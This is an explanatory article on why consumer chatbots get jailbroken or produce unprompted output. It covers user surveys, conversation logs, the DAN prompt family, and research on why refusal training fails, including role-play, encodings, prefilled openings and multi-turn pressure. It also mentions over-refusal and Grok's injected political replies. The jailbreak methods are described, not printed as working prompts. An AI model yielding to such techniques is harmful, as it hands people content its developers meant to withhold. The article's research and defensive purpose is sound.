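# Jailbreaking and unprompted replies in consumer chatbots: what users see and what causes it

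## How a chatbot turns a message into a reply

A consumer chatbot, or assistant, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which continues text by predicting what comes next. The provider adds hidden instructions, stored notes about the user, filters and a chat window. Users report two kinds of unexpected output: answers to requests the assistant should have refused, and remarks on subjects nobody raised.

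Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the assistant declines. The user still wants to know, so they reword the request and add a reason, and a few messages later the assistant gives them the steps.

In May 2025, an X user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's salary. Quartz reported that Grok gave a partial answer and then turned to racial violence in South Africa. When the user objected, Grok apologized and returned to the same subject. By the time Axios published *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), the reply was no longer visible on X. The user had done nothing to bring up South Africa, and xAI attributed the replies to a change in Grok's hidden instructions.

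Both replies came out of the same process, and it has only a few steps.

### What the model receives

The model receives more text than the line or two the user types. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains that every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developers trained it for chat. A token is a word or a piece of a word, represented as a number. The chat window displays the conversation as alternating speech bubbles, but underneath it is a single long string.

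The product's software assembles that string before the model runs. It starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. The system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, ran to 17,000 words in the spring of 2025, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The software may then add memory, which consists of notes or past chats that the product carries into a new conversation. Next come the earlier turns of the current conversation, followed by the user's new message.

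The software has to resend the earlier turns with each new message because the model does not otherwise retain the conversation between replies. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the conversation format for its gpt-oss models, which developers can run on their own machines, gives an example in which a user asks what 2 + 2 is and then asks "What about 9 / 2?" The input for the second reply contains the first question, the first answer and the new question. Without the first two, "What about" would have nothing to refer to. A mistake or an odd remark in an early reply therefore also becomes part of the input for every later reply, for as long as the software keeps it.

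Turn markers are special tokens in the string that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Different models use different markers. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that share a base model but not the same markers. Using the wrong markers with either model makes its performance drastically worse. Many models also need a marker at the end of the string to open the assistant's turn. A model always works by continuing the text, so if the software leaves this marker out, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it, which would seem bizarre to the user.

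Markers also carry roles, which identify whose words the model is processing. OpenAI's guide lists five. "System" covers basic facts such as the current date, "developer" holds what most people call the system prompt, "user" marks the person's messages, "assistant" marks the model's replies, and "tool" marks material returned by a tool, such as web search results. When instructions conflict, the model is meant to follow them in that order of priority, from "system" down to "tool". OpenAI's May 2024 document on the behaviour of its models (OpenAI, 2024) also specified that the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content of its reply and the signal that ends its turn.

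The labels are reliable as long as the application writes them, but the model processes everything as one sequence. Only training makes it give the system prompt more weight than a sentence in a web page, and even training that works well can be imperfect.

An example from Hugging Face shows how much the hidden part of the string can affect a reply. The system prompt tells a model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers in pirate dialect that humans cannot eat helicopters. The dialect would look like a malfunction to someone who could see only the question.

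### From scores to words

Once the string is complete, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The vocabulary is large: token numbers in OpenAI's guide run past 200,000. Scores can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The denominator sums over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the formula favours high scores.

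If a vocabulary has just three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the temperature is 1, the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. At this temperature, a gap of two points always makes one token about seven times as likely as the other.

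Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps, and the same scores give about 98%, 2% and 0.2%. Raising it to 2 gives 63%, 23% and 14%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token gets nearly all the probability and the randomness disappears.

The software then samples one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1, the least likely of the three tokens would come up about once in 24 draws. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different replies on different days, and a strange answer in a screenshot is hard to reproduce even when the screenshot is genuine.

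Sampling from the whole vocabulary would sometimes produce errors, because the many very unlikely tokens have a small combined probability of being chosen. If that probability were 0.1% at each step and any such token spoiled the sentence, a 500-token reply would contain at least one about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, treating the draws as independent). Providers therefore exclude the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude's software considers only the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. In the three-token example, a threshold of 0.99 would keep all three tokens, since the top two together reach only 96%, while a threshold of 0.95 would remove the third.

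The chosen token goes at the end of the string, and the model computes new scores and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an unlucky one near the start can send the rest of the answer in a direction the question did not suggest. Often this does no lasting harm, and Anthropic observes that Claude tends to recover well from isolated mistakes. That was one reason Anthropic's tests missed the faults the postmortem describes.

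An error in the model's arithmetic can also cause a bad reply, even when nothing is wrong with the user's message or the provider's instructions. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces a day of nonsensical replies to a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the product normally hides it. OpenAI says it has not trained the reasoning of its gpt-oss models to the same safety standards as their final answers, and advises developers not to show it to users. Before the user sees a reply, the provider may also run a classifier, a separate model that checks messages or replies and blocks those it classifies as forbidden.

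### Where answers and refusals come from

The scores that the formula turns into words come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of general text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text carries no labels for true and false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of being helpful. Given a question, it might answer or add four more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on conversations laid out with turn markers and use a reward signal, a score for each reply that makes similar replies more or less likely in future. This training gives the model its manner, including its politeness, favourite phrases and readiness to agree.

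Refusals also come mostly from post-training. A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines all or part of a request, and the model produces it in the same way as it produces a recipe. Training has raised the scores of words that decline in contexts that resemble forbidden requests. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that depends on how the model responds to the context. Further training can remove it, which the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls "fine-tuning circumvention". An assistant can answer a request it should decline, or decline a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. Two refusals that look alike on the screen can also have different causes, because the system prompt can add its own prohibitions and a classifier can stop a reply that the model would otherwise give.

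### Jailbreaks, injections, unprompted output and hallucinations

News reports and users' complaints often run four terms together. They differ in who caused the output and in whether anyone intended it.

A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to obtain output that the provider does not want and the assistant should refuse. NIST's term "direct prompting attack" includes jailbreaks. It refers to an attack by the system's primary user, who needs only the ability to send it messages. The user in the email example was attempting a jailbreak, whether or not they would have called it that.

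Prompt injection is also deliberate, but unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, it usually comes from someone outside the conversation and harms the user. The attacker hides instructions in a page, file or message. When the assistant reads it while doing a task for the user, it follows them as if they came from the user. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page may get an advertisement, or something worse, and have no idea why.

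Sources define jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. Willison (2024), a programmer who coined the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text from somebody else. It resembles an SQL injection, which passes commands to a database through a form. NIST also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, so a count of "prompt injections" may include jailbreaks.

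Unprompted output is content that neither the user's message nor the task called for, though someone other than the user may have caused it. According to xAI, for example, a change to Grok's prompt directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. In other cases nobody intended the output, as when ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024. PolitiFact lists Grok's remarks of May 2025 as made "without prompting" and sets them beside a later explanation that the chatbot had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". That explanation attributes much of the cause to users, so it would not explain the baseball reply.

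OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. Nobody intended these errors, but the replies did address the questions. Unprompted output differs because it doesn't belong in the reply, even if it is true. A single answer can have both faults.

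### Where an unwanted reply can enter

These terms classify replies by cause and intent, which users often cannot see. An off-topic paragraph might come from a line in the system prompt, a note in memory, or a web page the assistant has just read. Finding the source requires tracing the steps between message and reply, where such content can enter at six main points.

| Point of entry | Where it lies on the path | What the user may see |
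|---|---|---|
| The user's wording | The new message | An answer that the assistant should have refused |
| Hidden instructions | The system prompt | One topic or manner recurring in replies to unrelated questions |
| Trained habits | The scores that the model gives to tokens | Flattery, pet phrases, refusals of harmless requests |
| The computation | The arithmetic that turns scores into a chosen token | Nonsense, or characters from another script |
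| Misread input | The conversion of the message into tokens and turns | An answer to something the user did not say, or a continuation of the user's own message |
| Carried-over context | Memory, earlier turns, and pages or files that the assistant has read | Details from an old chat, or obedience to a stranger's instructions |

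## How many users try to get round the restrictions, and why

About a quarter of people in the UK who use a chatbot every week have tried to make it produce something it had refused, according to Grosse and Ebert's survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). This figure counts people, so it can be very different from figures based on conversation logs or forum posts, which measure something else.

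### The UK survey

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to screen 3,270 UK adults. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week. Some did not complete the main questionnaire, and the researchers excluded others who rushed through it, failed a quality check or turned out not to use chatbots. That left 906 people, 840 of whom used ChatGPT.

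The questions avoided the word "jailbreak" because people may jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it as jailbreaking. Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Those who answered yes then said whether they had ever tried to make it output something it "intentionally refused to at first".

Of the 834 people whose answers to the first question appear in the results, 483 (57.9%) had never encountered a refusal, 186 had encountered one and 165 had encountered several. Of the 351 who had encountered at least one, 231 (about two in three) had tried to get round it, about half of them more than once.

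The paper gives the share of jailbreakers as "a fourth" in one place and 28% in another. Both figures are based on the same 231 people, who make up 27.7% of the 834 who answered and 25.5% of all 906. The discussion section also gives the share as "nearly a third", which is too high by either calculation. If 35.7% of UK adults use chatbots weekly and a quarter of those have tried jailbreaking, that is about 9% of all UK adults, not counting anyone who uses chatbots less often.

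Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as an attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. Someone who rewords an innocent question about medicines after a refusal counts the same as someone who pastes in a long prompt to obtain instructions for a crime. Failed attempts count too, and the questionnaire did not cover what the person had wanted. One participant wrote that the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book, and the chatbot would not describe a gory scene.

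The survey could also have missed some people who had tried jailbreaking. Someone who started with a copied prompt and was never refused would not have reached the second question. Others may have forgotten an attempt or preferred not to admit to it. Three volunteers who tested an early version found the jailbreaking questions unclear, and the researchers rewrote them before the survey began.

The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), though Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2024. People who took up chatbots later may be less inclined to test them, so the share of users who did so in 2024 may not hold for today's users in either country.

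### Shared prompts and the history of "DAN"

Some users reword a request themselves, while others paste in a prompt someone else wrote and shared. This kind of sharing is older than ChatGPT. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used search and machine learning rather than a large language model. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes how members of the forum 4chan exchanged ways of getting Zo to say offensive things and kept track of which ones Microsoft had discovered. Members of the Zo team joined such forums to find out what to expect.

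OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early January users of its Reddit forum were sharing "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". This prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character without its usual restrictions, which can work because training has taught the model to play along as well as to refuse. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2025) gives a harmless example, in which a user asked the supposedly unrestricted ChatGPT for its biggest pet peeve and it said this was probably people who don't follow the rules.

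DAN soon existed in many versions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, the software site GitHub and specialist prompt websites. Many of the DAN variants differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

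Forums show which jailbreak prompts people recommend, but researchers need conversation logs to estimate how many people use them. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected logs for *WILDCHAT* by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text circulating online, and the researchers counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared.

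| Shared prompt | Users | Times used | Average uses per user | Replies that a toxicity detector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 531 | 2,337 | 4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 294 | 1,684 | 6 | 68% |
| Narotica | 211 | 3,903 | 18 | 62% |
| EroticaChan | 88 | 883 | 10 | 66% |
| Alphabreak | 72 | 356 | 5 | 38% |
| 4chan user | 56 | 408 | 7 | 61% |
| JailMommy | 45 | 274 | 6 | 71% |

DAN had the most users, but Narotica was sent most often, because its average user sent it 18 times, compared with about four times for DAN. A few persistent people can therefore account for much of the jailbreaking in a log. Users sent the seven prompts 9,845 times in total. Even if every use was a separate conversation, that is less than 1% of the collection, and the users account for at most 0.6% of the addresses.

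The figures of 0.6% and a quarter don't contradict each other, because they measure different behaviour. Zhao and colleagues counted seven copied texts on one website, while the UK survey covered any past attempt on any chatbot. Most survey respondents may never have seen a shared prompt.

The last column of the table gives the success rate, which Zhao and colleagues define as the share of uses in which either of two automatic detectors flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. About 52% of all 9,845 uses succeeded, and DAN's rate was far lower than the rest. This measure suits prompts that ask for erotica, and sexual content made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged across the collection. It suits DAN less well, since people used DAN for all sorts of questions. The answer about pet peeves would probably count as a failure, and so might politely worded instructions for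 something dangerous. DAN's low rate may also reflect its fame, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to train against it, but the table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

### What larger logs can show

WildChat's users were probably not typical. They needed no account, and Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *JailbreakHunter* that anonymous public services usually attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones, though they give no figures. They also point out that malicious users often keep successful prompts to themselves. Researchers who search logs for prompts known from forums will miss these.

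One way round this is to look at what people wrote instead of searching for known prompts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined WildChat with five other collections, including conversations from two hacking conventions. The 2,224,629 conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran them through toxicity detectors and recorded an unsuccessful jailbreak when only the user's text was toxic and a successful one when the reply was toxic too. They found 73,941 unsuccessful and 36,288 successful cases, together about 5% of the total.

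That 5% is a poor estimate of how often people try to jailbreak a chatbot. It would include someone who swears at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet formula but miss someone who politely asks for help with fraud. Creo and colleagues say they ignored intent because it is hard to measure in real conversations.

The change over time is more informative because the same detectors scored every month's data. In the WildChat part of the data, users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, but the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way. Zhao and colleagues had already attributed the drop mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. Users were asking for much the same things but getting them less often, so a success rate from before that date is weak evidence about the months after it, and weaker still about the models of 2026.

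### How much skill it takes

In the UK survey, people who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried a jailbreak. Skill may make success more likely, or people who enjoy experimenting may become skilled. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of experience by giving all participants the same task.

The researchers used social media and word of mouth to recruit 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a ten-point scale, and the researchers called them novices. They called the rest experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5, then a widely available model, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked, and half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples.

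The experts tended to get more detailed stories and to find more than one approach that worked, while some novices failed every time. Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the story, as did 11 experts, and the model refused them all. Nearly half of the novices then made small changes to the request, which also failed. Others found pretexts that worked, and these were more varied than the experts' attempts, perhaps because 41 of the experts were imitating prompts they already knew. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

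In comments afterwards, 33 of the 92 participants said they were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated in this way. The purpose of the experiment was to manipulate it, so their surprise suggests that many had expected to fail.

The experiment shows what people could do when researchers asked them to try and gave them a $15 gift card, not how many would try on their own. The task was fairly easy, because a fake news story is close to ordinary fiction. More of the novices might have failed with a request for something that has fewer innocent uses. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

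The logs support a similar conclusion. Creo and colleagues compared the conversations they had labelled as jailbreaks with normal ones on measures such as length, vocabulary and readability. The average difference was 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal conversations, but the groups were otherwise hard to tell apart. The labels depend on toxic language, so the finding may apply mainly to people who wanted sexual or abusive text. It still suggests that elaborate prompts such as DAN are a small part of what people write when they want something the chatbot should refuse.

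### Who tries, and for what reasons

In the UK survey, men were about twice as likely as women to have tried to get round the restrictions. The 231 people who had tried included 168 men and 60 women, or about 32% of the men in the sample and 16% of the women. Age made no significant difference once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests they ran. Very new and very long-standing users had tried more often than those in between. But when Grosse and Ebert put these characteristics into one statistical model, none of them reliably predicted who would try. Some characteristics, such as general technology skills and chatbot skills, overlap heavily, so their separate effects are hard to isolate.

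Participants could tick more than one motive, and 129 ticked exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 entertainment and 120 obtaining information. The differences are too small to matter. Sixty-five people ticked two motives and 38 ticked all three, so about 126 must have ticked just one. The paper gives 191, which does not fit its own totals. Women mentioned entertainment least often and men mentioned information least often, but those differences could easily be chance.

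The list of motives did not include causing harm or embarrassing the company, though it had a space for other reasons. This matters because Brinkman and Grudin found that many users of the chatbot Zo had hostile aims. Their team selected 2,000 users from Zo's first year, and at least three judges read each user's complete conversation history and decided on a main motive. Among those who didn't quickly lose interest, 31.2% wanted conversation, 16.7% were testing what Zo could do, and 16.1% were trolls, who typically hoped to trick it into saying something inappropriate and post the result to embarrass Microsoft. About 10% wanted sexual conversation, and 4% mainly wanted to abuse it.

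A troll would probably have ticked "fun or entertainment" on the UK questionnaire. But Zo's percentages are not a guide to ChatGPT, because people came to Zo for company and amusement. They don't represent all users either, because the team chose its sample to cover different platforms and levels of activity. The more useful finding is that almost everyone began by testing Zo and most then moved on to something else, so curiosity may explain someone's first attempt but not later ones.

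Forum posts also give evidence of motive, though they are biased towards what people find worth posting. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng first took the 200 posts with the most comments on ChatGPT's Reddit forum, but controversial subjects dominated, so they switched to a random sample. They drew 372 posts from the 10,866 made up to 9 January 2023, when an update brought stricter limits. In that sample, 201 posts were about playing with ChatGPT, and only 27 of those involved tricking it. Far more people wanted its "opinions" or nonsense to laugh at. Of the 27 posts, fourteen asked ChatGPT directly to drop its restrictions, ten gave the request a different purpose and three changed the language or encoding.

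Tricks for getting round the restrictions made up about 7% of posts, even among enthusiasts in the first weeks. The true figure may have been higher, because the researchers replaced deleted posts and those marked as unsuitable for work, which would have removed some of the sexual material that is common in WildChat. The posts also can't show how often the tricks worked, since people have more reason to share a trick that succeeded than one that failed.

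Intent is hard to judge even from a whole conversation. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examines 609 conversations that Korean users had posted of their chats with Luda, a chatbot with the character of a young woman that was popular in early 2021. Human annotators judged that 300 had no testing purpose, 109 were technical tests, 70 tried out social issues and 59 were attempts at dating or "taming" Luda. The rest were harassment or requests for private information. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, at 0.604 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4, given the same conversations, chose the annotators' label 38% of the time and often labelled casual chat as testing.

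### Whether "jailbreaking" is the right word

Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" accurately describes what most of their participants did, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may fit better. Their totals give this some support. Of the 120 people who wanted information, 38 also chose both entertainment and exploration, so at most 82 wanted information alone. At least 147 of the 231 participants (64%) therefore named entertainment or exploration among their reasons.

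But it is hard to infer what someone asked for from their motive. One person may request instructions for a weapon out of curiosity, and another may badly want information because the chatbot wrongly refused a question about their own medication. Without knowing the requests, nobody can say how many of the 231 attempts would have worried a provider.

The argument is strongest for over-refusals. If the assistant should have answered in the first place, a user who rewords the question is correcting a mistake, and "jailbreak" is the wrong word whatever their motive. The survey must include some such cases, such as the participant who had done "nothing wrong", but we can't tell how many. The word still fits when a user knows the refusal was intended and wants to see whether it will hold. It comes from software, where, as Yu and colleagues explain, it means bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions,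 and that meaning doesn't require bad intentions.

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) uses "jailbreaking" even more broadly, to include a way for people on social media to challenge accounts they suspect of being bots. A user replies to the account with an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow. The user wants to expose a bot posing as a person, and may have no interest in forbidden content. By Willison's definitions, this would be closer to prompt injection, because the user is trying to override the instructions of somebody else's application.

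Attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions can be unsafe even when users are only exploring. Grosse and Ebert give the example of a company chatbot with access to customer or payroll data, which a curious employee could use to obtain a colleague's salary. They recommend strong safeguards for such chatbots. For others, they suggest that providers might offer an experimental mode with looser limits and tell users plainly what it is.

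## Why a refusal can be talked round

Rewording a refused request sometimes works because refusal is only a learned tendency, and new wording changes the probabilities from which the software draws the reply. The softmax formula shows how large the change can be. Suppose a reply could open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token leads by five points at temperature 1. The answer token then has a probability of about 0.7%. Software with a threshold of 0.99 would drop it, and the model would refuse every time. If a rewording cuts the lead to four points, the answer token's probability rises to 1.8% and it stays in the draw. If the answer token leads by two points, its probability is 88%. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, reports a warning from Microsoft that a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone changes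 or repeats it.

### Training to help and training to refuse

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still use both terms, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes a large body of later work on them.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. Part of the conflict comes from the training method. For InstructGPT, an earlier model, OpenAI penalised moving too far from the base model's predictions, even during safety training.

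Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models, with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude none. They then added instructions about the form of the reply that left little room for a refusal, and GPT-4 answered seven requests with one set of instructions and eight with another. When they altered each set so that it no longer conflicted with refusing, those numbers fell to two and zero, which showed that the conflict made the difference rather than the extra text. Claude answered no requests with one of the original sets and five with the other.

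Role-play, claims of authority and demands about the form of a reply all exploit competing objectives.

### Inputs that refusal training missed

Mismatched generalisation means that a model can interpret inputs its refusal training never covered, because its general training text is far larger and more varied than the set of examples used to train it to refuse.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. Wei and colleagues put the 32 requests into an encoding that people rarely use in conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not make sense of them, and 91% of its replies were too confused or off-topic to classify. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered 34% of the requests, compared with 3% in plain English. It could read more kinds of text than the weaker model, but it did not refuse as reliably in all of them. Methods that use translation, encoding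 or unusual document formats exploit this gap.

Training a model against one family of jailbreak methods did not stop the others from working. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attempt, and even a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods worked against the model. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because each new ability adds inputs that refusal training has to cover.

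They could not inspect either company's models or training data, so they described their confirmation of both explanations as indirect.

### Why the opening words matter

Refusal training also affects some parts of a reply much more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. The model began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

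The base model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the model continue, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned from general text that someone who starts by declining seldom goes on to help. Refusal training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening of a reply.

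To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their base models one token at a time. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the chat model gives to token i, and qᵢ is the base model's. Suppose the chat model gives a 95% probability to the opening of a refusal and 5% to everything else, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then about 2.0. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence at each token of harmful replies and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, where the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model would.

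Ordinary testing can miss this pattern, called shallow safety alignment. The probability of a complete harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 60% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest at 90%. The probability of the complete reply falls from 54% to 0.09%, so a tester who asks plainly will almost never see one. But if the harmful opening does occur, the rest still follows 90% of the time.

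A chatbot can begin a harmful reply through chance in sampling or because a prompt makes that opening more likely. When tests supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens supplied, the rate was 57.0%. Methods that influence how a reply begins exploit the fact that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens.

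Qi and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from the examples used in training. People who write example answers have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Developers who train with a reward signal score replies the model has written itself. Once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests start with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at stopping halfway through a harmful reply.

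*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. In the simplest form of training, each correction raises the right token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 5% gets 95% of the maximum correction, and a token at 99% gets 1%. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it less.

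Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later tokens become almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 50%, where the correction is still half its maximum. The measurements therefore support a weaker effect than the one in the proof, and the researchers present them as evidence for a softer version of their assumption. They also argue that, at any point in a reply, a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, so protecting only the opening would not be enough.

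### How earlier replies affect later ones

The same tendency applies across a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the text the model continues. After several helpful answers on a subject, another helpful answer fits the text better than an abrupt refusal. Earlier turns can also make a request look different than it would alone.

Microsoft researchers measured this second effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small open model. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using only the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes text. The classifier was right 99.7% of the time on single exchanges.

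The researchers then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful reply. Keeping each reply the same, they varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received. As the model received more of it, the classifier tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens harmful, and the drop was usually sharpest when they added the first earlier exchange. When they hid the model's own earlier replies, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose in some conversations and changed little in others, so the user's messages seem to account for much of the drop. Removing the markers that identified earlier replies as the assistant's made almost no difference.

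Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that such conversations may succeed because no single message contains enough explicit harm to prompt a refusal, and by the end the model represents even a harmful reply as fairly harmless. Methods that spread a request over several messages depend on this effect of context. The evidence covers only five successful conversations, one method and two versions of one model. The classifier may also have picked up some difference between long and short conversations that is unrelated to harm.

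A longer conversation does not by itself seem to weaken refusals much. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one harmless exchange on a related subject before each harmful request. Its detector of the model's internal refusal signal responded to 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the extra exchange. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single requests with longer tasks in which a model uses software tools. Four of the eight models refused more often in the longer tasks and four less often, but the two tests were built separately and were not a controlled comparison.

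Longer conversations also give a user more chances to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) cautions that one multi-turn method may outperform another simply because it makes more attempts.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports that conversations that began with a firm refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with partial help. But in its statistical model, safer first replies predicted safer conversations, so the first reply still gives some information about what follows.

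### Which explanation fits current models

Since 2025, researchers have tested these explanations by looking at models' hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of three small open models at the end of the user's message and at the end of the markers after it, just before the reply starts. At the end of the message, the states clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while just before the reply they clustered mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

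To check that these signals were separate, the researchers altered the model's hidden states. They gave it harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families.

The researchers then found that some successful jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high, so the model recognised the harm but answered anyway. This fits competing objectives, and also a version of mismatched generalisation in which a model learns to recognise harm in more kinds of input than it learns to refuse. But persuasion sometimes lowered the harm signal itself, which neither explanation describes very well.

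Models that reason before answering show a similar split. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a detector to estimate from a model's hidden state how likely it was to refuse. In models with poor safety results, the estimated likelihood of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Better-trained models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

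Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched off 3% of the heads, the poorly trained models gave harmful replies less than 10% of the time. The models had evidently kept the ability to refuse, but those heads were suppressing it.

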